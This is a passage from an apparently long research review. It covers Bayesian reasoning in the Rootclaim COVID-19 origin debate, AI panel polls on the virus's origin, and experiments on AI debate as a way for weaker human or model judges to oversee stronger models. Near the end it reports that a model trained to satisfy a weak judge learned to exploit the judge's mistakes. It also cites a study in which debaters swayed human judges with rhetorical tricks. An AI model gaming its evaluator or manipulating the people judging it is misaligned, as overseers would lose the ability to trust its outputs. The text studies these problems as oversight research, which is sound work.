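The results span 23 orders of magnitude from Wilf to Miller, but this exaggerates the real disagreement because Miller's extreme odds were a parody. He multiplied some twenty small probabilities to mock a figure Wilf had mentioned in the debate, 700 million to one for a laboratory origin, which made no allowance for human error. Wilf's entry in the table is more cautious because it includes that allowance. Alexander later apologized for presenting Miller's odds as a serious estimate.

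Without Miller, the estimates span about six orders of magnitude. The four analysts other than Miller and Wilf all favour a natural origin, and their estimates differ by a factor of about 80. A factor of 80 could still matter a great deal on a more evenly balanced question, where it would raise a credence of 10% to 90%.

Multiplying the probabilities is safe only if each one accounts for the others. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would pick an unusual cleavage site, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add an unusual amino acid in front of it. The chance of both is 1 in 200 if the choices are unrelated, but a team testing unusual sites might well do both.

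The judges had limited trust in their own calculations. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before adding a calculation that he doubted was appropriate. Van Treuren thought that Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to decide which evidence to include and what value to give it. Alexander's first calculation contained errors and gave a 99.999% probability of a natural origin. He planned to ignore it and keep believing about 90%. As with language models, the probability a person publishes can therefore differ a good deal from what they believe.

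### Rootclaim's objections

Wilf complained about how the debate treated extreme numbers. He gave the example of a DNA test that would match only one innocent person in a billion by chance. A match is much weaker than billion-to-one evidence of guilt, because laboratory mistakes and planted samples are much more common than chance matches. For the same reason, he had put the chance of the furin cleavage site arising naturally at about 1 in 20, although he said he could have argued for 1 in a million. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) maintains that when the judges couldn't decide between two numbers, they took "some average of the two", which rewarded the less cautious side.

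If one side claims a factor of 10,000 for its best evidence and the other a factor of 20, a judge who accepts both will favor the first side by 500 to 1. If both had capped their claims at 20, the two would cancel. The judges replied that they had relied mainly on ordinary reasoning and used the calculations as a supplement. Alexander accepted Wilf's general point but saw no clear point at which to stop applying it. If someone lists a hundred ways in which the sun might fail to rise tomorrow and cautiously gives each a 1% chance, the chance of a sunrise falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

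Most of the disagreement came down to the market. Its weight is a likelihood ratio:

P(first known cluster at the market | natural origin) / P(first known cluster at the market | laboratory origin)

Miller reasoned that about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so a laboratory outbreak would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surfacing there. If a natural outbreak was almost sure to start at the market, then an outbreak there is about 10,000 times as likely under a natural origin as under a laboratory origin. Wilf put the chance for a natural outbreak below 3%, because an animal virus could reach people in many other places, and thought it overconfident to put the chance for a laboratory outbreak below 1%. That makes the ratio 3 at most. Alexander started with 10,000 and divided by four, because the market offered perhaps a quarter of the city's opportunities for a jump from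 animals. He then divided by five, because Wilf's confidence made him think he might be missing something, and got 500.

Rootclaim calculated that if Alexander treated the market as negligible evidence, his other numbers would give a 94% probability of a laboratory origin. Disagreement about the market could therefore lead two people to opposite conclusions even if they agreed about nearly everything else.

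Wilf's best argument for a low ratio was that COVID-19 later reappeared at seafood markets in places that had been free of it, although nobody thinks it came from live animals there. The markets might just be good places for the virus to spread. Alexander replied that investigators traced most of these outbreaks to imported frozen goods or to people who had arrived from infected countries. In Beijing, they found the virus on sealed salmon from the supplier of the stall where the outbreak seemed to have started. He conceded that Chinese authorities have a motive to favour explanations involving frozen food. In response to Wilf's claim that markets looked risky only in hindsight, he cited scientific papers from 2004 and 2006 that had identified live-animal markets as a danger.

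Rootclaim also complained that the format favoured "the debater with more memorized knowledge". The Future of Life Foundation quotes this complaint in its announcement of a later competition for AI research methods, which uses the debate's record as a test case. Wilf wanted future debates to be in writing, with more chances to learn what the judges were thinking. Alexander sympathized with both changes but doubted they would have changed the result. Wilf had conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world. The judges had no sure way to tell whether that knowledge reflected a better grasp of the truth or just a larger supply of rebuttals.

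Alexander suggested that Wilf train five other people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they reached similar probabilities without comparing notes. Agreement would show that the method gives consistent answers, but not that those answers are right.

### The dispute since the debate

Specialists lean towards a natural origin but are not unanimous. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries. Overall, they considered a natural origin more likely, though about a fifth favoured a research accident. Débarre and Hensel, writing in a journal of the French Academy of Sciences, conclude that the available data point to the wildlife trade at the Huanan market. Fairfield and Charman, in *Recasting the Debate on COVID-19 Origins in Bayesian Terms*, describe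 significant disagreement among qualified experts, some of whom consider the question settled while others find the evidence weak.

Weissman (2026) still disputes that the outbreak's first cases were at the market. He cites the 2021 report by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China, which dates the first known case to December 8 and reports no link between that patient and the market. In the debate, Miller had said that the patient went into hospital on December 8 for dental trouble and fell ill with COVID-19 only on the 16th, after the first market cases. The order of the earliest cases therefore depends partly on how much one trusts a single patient's reported dates.

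Official bodies disagree too. In January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group found that the weight of the available evidence favoured a jump from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it requested.

### Two AI panels

Opper's *AI Roundtable* is a free website where anyone can put a question to a panel of language models. Users have run at least two panels on the origin of COVID-19. In Poll mode, each model picks an answer and gives its reasons without any information about the others. Debate mode starts the same way and, according to Opper's *About the AI Roundtable*, adds a second round only if the models disagree. In that round, each model receives the others' names, votes and reasons, and may change its vote.

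Opper's *Was Covid-19 created in a lab?* records a Debate, and Opper's *the covid-19 virus originated from the chinese wuhan lab?* records a Poll.

| | "Created in a lab" | "Originated from the Chinese Wuhan lab" |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Debate | Poll |
| Voted No | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonar Pro, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4 |
| Voted Yes | none | Grok 4.20 |
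| Rounds | one, by the site's rules | one |
| Changes of vote | none shown | not possible |

According to the first page, all six models agreed "after discussion". But under the site's rules, their unanimous first vote should have ended the session before any discussion. Opper labels models that switch sides "changed mind", and no model on this panel has that label. The six models gave the same answer separately, so their agreement doesn't show convergence. The reviewer model that wrote the summary still credited two models with the "most technical pushback", although none had argued the other side.

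Wording alone could make a model vote differently on the two questions. Suppose a model assigns a 45% probability to a natural origin, 30% to the accidental escape of a natural virus from the Wuhan laboratory, and 25% to the escape of a virus engineered there. It should vote No on whether the virus was created in a laboratory, which it considers 25% likely, and Yes on whether the virus came from the Wuhan laboratory, which it considers 55% likely. Three models on the first panel, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, explicitly distinguished creating the virus in a laboratory from leaking it.

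We can't tell from the two records how much the wording mattered. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the only models on both panels, and each voted No both times. The single Yes came from Grok 4.20, which had not answered the first question. Grok 4.1 Fast, from the same developer, had voted No on creation and also argued against a leak, so it would probably have voted No on the second question too. That suggests the Yes came from a difference between the two Grok models, or from chance in a single sample, more than from the wording. Separating these causes would require putting both questions to the same models many times.

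The second question also led some models to apply a different standard of proof. Claude Opus 4 voted No because nobody had established a laboratory origin, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so because the question stated a laboratory origin as fact. By that standard, a model that thought a laboratory origin 60% likely could still vote No. Neither panel asked its models for probabilities, so a No vote could mean anything from near certainty that the virus did not come from a laboratory to mild doubt that it did.

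### What a unanimous panel can show

Opper describes agreement among five leading models as "a stronger signal than any single answer". But all six models on the first panel appealed to what most scientists or scientific reviews have concluded, and five used the word "consensus". If each is mainly reporting the published majority view, their errors are closely correlated, and six matching answers are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

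If the models' votes depend only on the published literature, they would be the same whether the virus came from an animal or from a laboratory accident that the literature had missed. For someone who already knows that literature, the likelihood ratio of the models' agreement is then 1, and the agreement should not change their view. Someone who has read nothing on the subject can still learn from the vote which view dominates in print, which is evidence about the virus to the extent that scientists would have noticed if that view were wrong. But the survey of specialists is more informative even for that purpose, because a panel whose members all report the majority view will vote 6 to 0 whether the experts are divided 80 to 20 or 99 to 1.

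Models might add something of their own if they checked one another's arguments. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote that the furin cleavage site "appears in other wild coronaviruses", while Grok 4.20 counted the site as evidence for a laboratory origin because it is uncommon in natural sarbecoviruses. Both statements are true, since other coronaviruses have such sites but the closest relatives of SARS-CoV-2 do not. Wilf's and Miller's sides argued over this comparison for hours in front of the judges. The two Groks were on different panels, and neither had to respond to the other.

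## AI debates on COVID-19 and climate claims before people with prior beliefs

The origin of COVID-19 remains an open question, but specialists largely agree on many narrower claims about the disease that parts of the public dispute. Rahman and colleagues used such claims to study how AI debate affects people who already hold strong opinions.

### Claims, judges and sessions

The 121 expert-checked claims came from CheckCOVID, a larger collection. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, screened the collection and kept claims that a non-expert could plausibly believe or disbelieve, that people might judge based on their existing opinions, and that didn't give away the answer in their wording. Rahman and colleagues made the final selection by hand. Examples include the claims that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prospects of hospital patients and that talking can release droplets that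 hang in the air for 8 to 14 minutes.

The judges came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, chosen from 650 US residents who filled in a survey of their beliefs. The sceptics believed that the COVID-19 virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge received up to 15 claims related to the survey questions.

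A judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them in each round. Afterwards the judge answered again, gave a new confidence and wrote a reason. In the consultancy format, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer, also over three rounds. The AI advisers could cite web pages, but the judges had no access to those pages.

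All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Each format produced 448 usable sessions. The order and selection give debate an advantage, because its judges had more practice and had already shown that they weighed arguments with care. Debate judges were only slightly better informed at the start, with 63.2% of first answers correct compared with 61.4% in consultancy, but skill at weighing arguments would show only in the second answers.

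### What the debates changed

Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% of the time after consultancy. The table divides the sessions by the judges' prior beliefs. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages Rahman and colleagues report.

| Judges and format | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right |
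|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 20 | 36 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | 52 | 35 |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 23 | 38 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 33 | 44 |

The paper's best-known figures are the gaps between the two formats in the "right after" column, which are 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Treating every session as independent gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 24 points for mainstream judges and about −4 to 14 for sceptics. The true intervals are probably wider, because each judge contributed several sessions. The gap for sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

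Mainstream judges corrected about as many wrong answers after debates (36 of 83) as after consultancy, where they heard a single adviser (35 of 83). But they abandoned only 20 of 149 correct answers after debates, compared with 52 of 144 after consultancy. Hearing an opponent seems to have protected them from being talked out of correct answers.

Whether debate helps judges more than a single adviser therefore depends largely on how often the adviser argues for the true answer. Across both groups, judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct adviser, 37% after hearing an incorrect one, and 70% after a debate. On these figures, a single adviser who argued for the true answer more than about 70% of the time would have served the judges better than a debate. Consultancy scored poorly partly because the experiment had the adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time.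 That split is reasonable for testing a system nobody can trust yet, but it understates how well judges would do with an adviser that usually tells the truth.

### Why the sceptics' gain looks smaller

Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics about equally, raising their accuracy by 6.9 and 7.0 points respectively, even though the sceptics started further from the labels. The gaps of 15.2 and 4.7 points differ because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5.0.

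Most of that contrast comes from sessions in which the adviser was wrong. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, mainstream judges gave way in 46 of 76 sessions and sceptics in 25 of 64. When the adviser defended a judge's initial wrong answer, sceptics moved to the right answer anyway in 13 of 47 sessions and mainstream judges in 4 of 43. Both patterns would make sense if the sceptics trusted a lone AI adviser less, but there are other possible explanations, including chance. In a regression that allowed for repeated answers from the same person, the difference between the groups in debate's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

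The sceptics' first answers matched the labels about 60% of the time, only a few percentage points less often than the mainstream group's. Rahman and colleagues had sorted people by broad opinions, which predicted their answers on specific claims only weakly. For example, the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones may be easy to accept for someone who distrusts masks and harder for someone who favours them. Other claims, such as one that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure, don't obviously suit either camp.

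A judge's initial confidence is a better measure of distance. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong initial answers held with a confidence of 40 or less, 50.0% of those held with a confidence between 40 and 70, and 33.3% of those above 70. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the mistakes in this last group, but the difference from debate could be due to chance.

Confident people can keep their answer without being stubborn. Suppose a debate supplies evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is false as if it is true. A judge who thought the claim was 60% likely to be true should drop to 33% and change sides. A judge who started at 90% should drop to 75% and still answer "true". Both have responded correctly, but a count of changed answers would include only the first.

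### Confidence after the argument

Rahman and colleagues also tracked judges' confidence, using a measure that rises when a judge becomes surer of a right answer or less sure of a wrong one. After debates, it rose by 15.3 points for mainstream judges and 14.6 for sceptics. After consultancy, it fell by 12.6 points for mainstream judges and rose by 6.9 for sceptics, though that rise could be chance. About four in ten debate sessions still brought no improvement.

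Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after became more confident in their wrong answers, by 9.9 points in debates and 20.0 points in consultancy. Hearing the true side argued may have limited the increase, but it did not make these judges less confident on average.

The judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Before the debates, the judges did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%, and afterwards they did slightly better. This is still a modest result, because they would have scored about 0.21 if they had all reported 70% confidence after every debate. Their actual ratings scored worse mainly because judges who reported more than 80% confidence were right much less often than that.

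The confidence scale may be part of the problem. Judges who gave a confidence of 40 or less before a debate were right about 57% of the time. They were probably using low numbers to mean "not sure", so treating those numbers as probabilities in a Brier score makes the judges look worse calibrated than they were. That would affect both debate and consultancy, so it doesn't explain why debate did better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also found that human judges were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy, on reading questions where prior opinions hardly matter.

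### Whether the two groups converged

Mainstream judges were 2.2 points more accurate than sceptics before the debates and 2.1 points more accurate afterwards, as both groups moved towards the labels by about the same amount. With consultancy, mainstream judges went from 4 points ahead of the sceptics to 8 points behind.

Two people can still agree more often without the gap in their accuracy changing if both become more accurate, because two people who are both right about a true-or-false claim also agree. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, a mainstream judge and a sceptic would have agreed on about 53% of claims before the debates and 58% after. This increase is small, and it is only an estimate because Rahman and colleagues don't report how often the two groups agreed on the same claim.

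Any such convergence would be more informative than most agreement between AI agents, because no judge saw another's answers and so none could have changed an answer just to fit in. But all the judges heard arguments from the same model, GPT-4o, and a misleading argument it repeated across sessions could push both groups toward the same wrong answer. The evidence that the judges moved mostly in the right direction comes from the labels, not from their agreement.

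### What the labels assume

A label of "true" here means that experts found support for the claim in journals. Such labels suit some claims better than others. Trials can answer whether hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients, but the claim that flight allowed bats to evolve defences against viruses is a hypothesis about the distant past. A judge who gives that claim 60% may be more reasonable than one who gives it 95%, whatever its label.

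Occasional random errors in the labels would change the result only slightly. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a true advantage of 11 points would be measured as about 10. An error shared by the whole literature would be worse, because the evidence in the debates came from much the same sources as the labels. Rahman and colleagues searched the web and gave the advisers factual pages supporting the true version of each claim and misinformation supporting the false one. They note that the factual pages were abundant, whereas the misinformation often required targeted searches of unreliable sites. The debater on the true side therefore had more and better material to cite. If the literature were wrong about a claim, the debater defending the error would have that advantage, and the experiment would count the judges' move towards the error as an improvement.

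This also makes the result less informative about open questions such as the origin of COVID-19, where both sides can cite scientific papers and official reports. Judges who can tell a well-sourced case from a badly sourced one may do no better than chance when both are well sourced.

In the NeurIPS conference version of the study, Rahman and colleagues also had people judge climate claims, though this test was less detailed. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. Since the COVID-19 advantage was 10, the climate advantage was presumably nearer 4. They had earlier tried model judges on 184 climate claims, about four-fifths of them labelled true. A judge who always answered "true" would score about 80% on that set, so high accuracy would mean little by itself.

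### Model judges with human profiles

In a second experiment on the COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with models. GPT-4o played each judge using a profile of the person's age, education, politics and other details, and their yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether masks give real protection. When judging debates, these model judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters could read the profile and 77.3% if they couldn't. The human judges had scored 70.1%, GPT-4o without a profile 69.8%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%.

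The profiles raised accuracy, but apparently not by making the model judge more like people. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of the claims without a profile and 66.1% with one. It matched real sceptics less often when playing a sceptic (64.8%) than when it had no profile (70.4%).

Judges who are often right will often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated, so their agreement is better compared with the rate that their accuracy alone would produce. For people and GPT-4o without a profile, that expected rate is about 58%, and actual agreement was ten points higher. With a profile, the expected rate is about 61%, and actual agreement was only five points higher. The model therefore seems to have shared fewer of the human judges' mistakes when it had a profile. That is useful in a second opinion, but it makes the model a poor stand-in for sceptical people in predicting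 how they would respond to a debate. In consultancy, however, the profiles brought the model closer to people, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

It is also unclear how much of the model judges' accuracy came from the debates. A person's first answer shows what they believed before hearing any arguments, so any improvement can be credited to the session, but a model's training data may already have included the relevant studies. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen only sometimes did better with a debate than when it judged the claim unaided. Elasky and Nakasako tested whether the arguments mattered on coding problems and visual puzzles by removing all the speeches and showing the model judge only the proposed answers. Its accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition, and debate gave no meaningful advantage over consultancy. Those tasks are very different from judging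 COVID-19 claims, but the same check would show whether the 78.5% came from the arguments or from GPT-4o's training.

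## AI debates on one hundred scientific claims, judged by people and by models

Carro and colleagues asked every judge, human or model, to answer both before and after the debate, which helps separate what the arguments added from what the judge already knew. Their study, which the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted for its December 2026 meeting, covers 507 people in five experiments and more than 75,000 decisions by models. In its best-known result, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the model judges showed no clear improvement.

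### The hundred claims

Carro and colleagues chose ten developments in science and technology that few people follow closely, such as planets around other stars and mirror-image versions of the molecules in living things. For each topic they wrote a general pair of statements, one true and one false, and then ten narrower pairs. The general pair on supersonic aircraft is about whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. One of the narrower pairs is about American policy in the 1970s. Its true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, and its false statement is that the country funded exploratory research and then decided such flights would not be viable.

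The false statement in each pair fits the false general belief, so someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to choose it. Carro and colleagues also matched the two statements in length and detail.

They drew the true statements from sources such as NASA, but no specialists checked the pairs, and a few labels are open to argument. For example, one statement labeled true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which depends on what counts as an organ. Most of the pairs, though, concern facts that few people know but specialists do not dispute.

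### Corrections and losses

A debate can change a judge's answer in two directions. A correction is a change from wrong to right, and a loss is a change from right to wrong. Accuracy depends on the difference between them:

change in accuracy = (corrections − losses) / number of judges

Suppose 20 of 100 judges change their answers. If 15 switch from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. If those numbers are reversed, it falls by 10. An experimenter who counted only changed answers would record 20% in both cases.

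The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from a single group of 92 participants, though the abstract and the Argentine newspaper El Cronista both give it beside the total of 507. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it, so their answers at that point belong in the same comparison. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

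| Group | People | Right before | Corrections | Losses | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 19 | 4 | 53 (57.6%) |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 21 | 7 | 80 (63.0%) |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 18 | 14 | 57 (54.3%) |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 157 (48.5%) | 58 | 25 | 190 (58.6%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 16 | 18 | 39 (48.8%) |

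The combined gain is 10 points, smaller than the published 16 but better supported. If 92 people guessed at random, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time, so the first group's final score alone is weak evidence that its members could tell true claims from false ones. With 324 people, random guessing would produce 190 or more right answers only about 0.1% of the time.

People who heard a single adviser (consultancy) changed their answers more often than people who read a debate (43% against 26%), but they switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. The adviser argued for the false statement in half of the sessions, so a judge who always deferred would have been right half the time. Consultancy corrected 41% of wrong answers and debate corrected 35%, but people abandoned 44% of their right answers after consultancy and 16% after a debate. As with the mainstream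 judges in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, adding a second debater did more to protect right answers than to correct wrong ones.

The single adviser also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the first debate group. But people who reported confidence of at least 75 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the sample.

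In the remaining experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Of these, 50.6% answered the first question correctly and 58.4% the second. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related claims. It may, but the second score is not statistically distinguishable from guessing, and the two questions may differ in difficulty.

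Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the people who had read debates into groups of three and counted their answers as votes. The accuracy of simple majorities rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, although individual accuracy had risen by only 13 points. Weighting the votes by confidence produced the highest human score, 65.3%. The votes add no new evidence to the individual results, because majorities exaggerate small advantages. If three independent voters are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p), so a rise in p from 45% to 58% lifts the majority from 42.5% to 61.9%.

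### Why the first group began below chance

Guessing between two statements gives an average score of 50%, and the way Carro and colleagues selected people kept the average near that figure. They wanted about half of the judges to hold the false general belief, so they randomly removed some members of any camp that was too large. People's specific answers matched their general beliefs about 67% of the time. If that rate had been the same in both camps, a balanced group would have scored 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 33% = 50%, regardless of how much the public knows about the topics.

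In the group of 92, the 45 people with the false general belief chose the false specific statement 80% of the time, while the 47 with the true belief chose the true one only 62% of the time. The false statements, which were written to be plausible, apparently appealed even to people who had the general fact right. Luck may have contributed too, since 92 people guessing at random would get 38 or fewer right about 6% of the time, and the other groups all started with between 50% and 52% correct.

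The low starting score therefore reflects the choice of people and the wording of the claims more than public knowledge of science. It also made corrections more likely than losses, because there were more wrong answers to change than right ones. If the 23 people who changed their answers had been a random selection from the 92, there would have been about 13 or 14 corrections and 9 or 10 losses. There were actually 19 corrections and 4 losses, so the arguments seem to have helped.

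The debates also narrowed the accuracy gap between the two camps from 37 points to 26. Across the three debate groups, people with the true general belief went from 65% right to 70%, and people with the false one went from 28% to 44%. People with the false belief were almost as easy to correct, changing 33% of their wrong answers compared with 38% in the other camp. But they were more likely to abandon right answers, changing 11 of 40 compared with 14 of 117 in the other camp.

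### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

Both debaters in these experiments were the same model with the same instructions, so neither had a systematic advantage in style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side such an advantage in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong early claim that might influence how people judged the rest. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

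The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), counting debates where that side was right as well as those where it was wrong. None of the four techniques had a clear effect alone, because few people saw each one. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the other. Tricks chosen without such a test might work less well, but a debater trained to win would get that kind of feedback constantly. If a shift of this size carried over to the hundred claims, tricks used only by the false side would cancel most of the 10-point gain.

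### The model judges

Carro and colleagues had five commercial models judge the debates without telling them what to believe. Each model judged nearly all of the 100 pairs of arguments twice, once in each order.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, three debate groups | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
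| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

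The last two columns make the models look better than the change in their accuracy does. All five kept more of their right answers than people did, and only Claude Sonnet 4 corrected a much smaller share of its wrong ones. The models gained little mainly because they had so few wrong answers to correct. If a judge corrects a share c of its wrong answers and loses a share l of its right ones, a debate raises its accuracy only when

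accuracy before < c / (c + l)

For people, this threshold was 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.16), or about 69%. People who started at 85% and changed their answers at the same rates would have fallen to about 77%.

That calculation is rough, because people who knew enough to start at 85% would probably hold their right answers more firmly. The questions that a strong model gets wrong may also be unusually hard or have faulty labels. Still, much of the contrast in the study's title, that people correct their judgements and weaker models do not, comes from the different starting points.

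Three small, openly available models did worse. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5 7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. Much of the error came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A judge that always chose the side it read first would be right exactly half the time, whatever the debaters wrote.

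Carro and colleagues also instructed each model to hold either the true or the false general belief, to make the start more even. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, close to what people achieved. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed on average.

The averages hide that both models became more accurate with the true belief and less accurate with the false one. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 91% to 93% right with the true belief and from 13% to 8% with the false one. GPT-5.2 went from 86% to 99% and from 17% to 6%, respectively. By contrast, debates on the same hundred claims had brought people with opposite beliefs closer together.

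An instructed belief may not behave like a real one, though. The prompts required the model to answer authentically from its assigned perspective and ignore its general knowledge, but also allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept choosing the false statement may have been following the instruction to hold its assigned belief. GPT-5.2's results suggest this, because without an assigned belief it corrected many of its errors and rarely gave up a correct answer. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the conflicting instructions may explain part of the mixed results.

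Adding more model judges did not reliably improve accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer after reading a debate, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

### Explaining the gap between people and models

Carro and colleagues' main explanation is that debate helps most when it gives a judge information the judge lacks. The models' training data probably included the relevant facts, which most of the people did not know. Earlier experiments support this explanation, since model judges did benefit from debate when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. But *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which is part of that earlier work, suggests that prior knowledge does not explain the whole gap. Neither kind of judge could see the text, and people still did better than models in every format.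 With a single adviser, for example, people were right 78% of the time and models 54%. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so the human advantage may have shrunk since then.

Carro and colleagues suggest a second explanation, that debate works best when the judge is less able than the debaters, but not by too much. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Claude Opus 4.5 in ability to learn much from it, and the small models may have been too weak to assess its arguments. People don't fit this account well, because they gained from the debates even though Carro and colleagues place them furthest from the debaters in ability. The explanation works only if judging an argument takes different skills from knowing the answer, and people are better at judging arguments than small models are. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the difference in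 ability directly.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspected in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that models have little practice at weighing two opposing cases because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly. They proposed training models specifically as debate judges.

A weak model judge can still be useful, at least in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged a stronger model's work during training. When the stronger model was trained only to satisfy the judge, it soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic that attacked the stronger model's answers kept the judge's performance up throughout training and improved the mathematics results. The critic also needed limits, because without them it too might learn to exploit the judge.

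### Judges as strong as the debaters

Carro and colleagues did not have Claude Opus 4.5 judge its own debates, so their study can't show whether a model improves by doing so. Among the judges with no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 showed a clear gain, and it was one of the stronger judges. That is a reason not to assume that debate becomes useless as the judge approaches the debaters in ability.

Kenton and colleagues tested a judge as capable as the debaters, using older models. On questions where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5 was less accurate after reading a debate between copies of itself than when it answered directly. It could have found most of the good arguments itself, and half of what it read argued for the wrong answer. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, also did worse with a debate. Of the two judges in between, GPT-3.5 did slightly better and Gemini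 Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on when debate helps a judge. One agent proposed a solution to a coding problem or visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, by 7 to 16 points on the judge's average accuracy across right and wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate had no effect in the other two, where the critic and judge were about equally good at this and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them.

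The largest gain, 15.7 points, came when Claude Opus 4.5 judged debates between copies of its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Working alone, Opus 4.6 solved 61% of the puzzles and Opus 4.5 solved 29%. By this account, two models with similar general rankings can still differ enough on a particular task for debate to help.

If the same conditions apply to factual claims, Claude Opus 4.5 would gain little from judging its own debates on the hundred pairs. But Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Their critic was also free to agree with a correct answer, whereas one of Carro and colleagues' debaters always had to defend a false one. Elasky and colleagues found that the judge got nearly all the benefit from one independent critique, and that removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

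## Debaters assigned a side: what persuades, and how confidence grows

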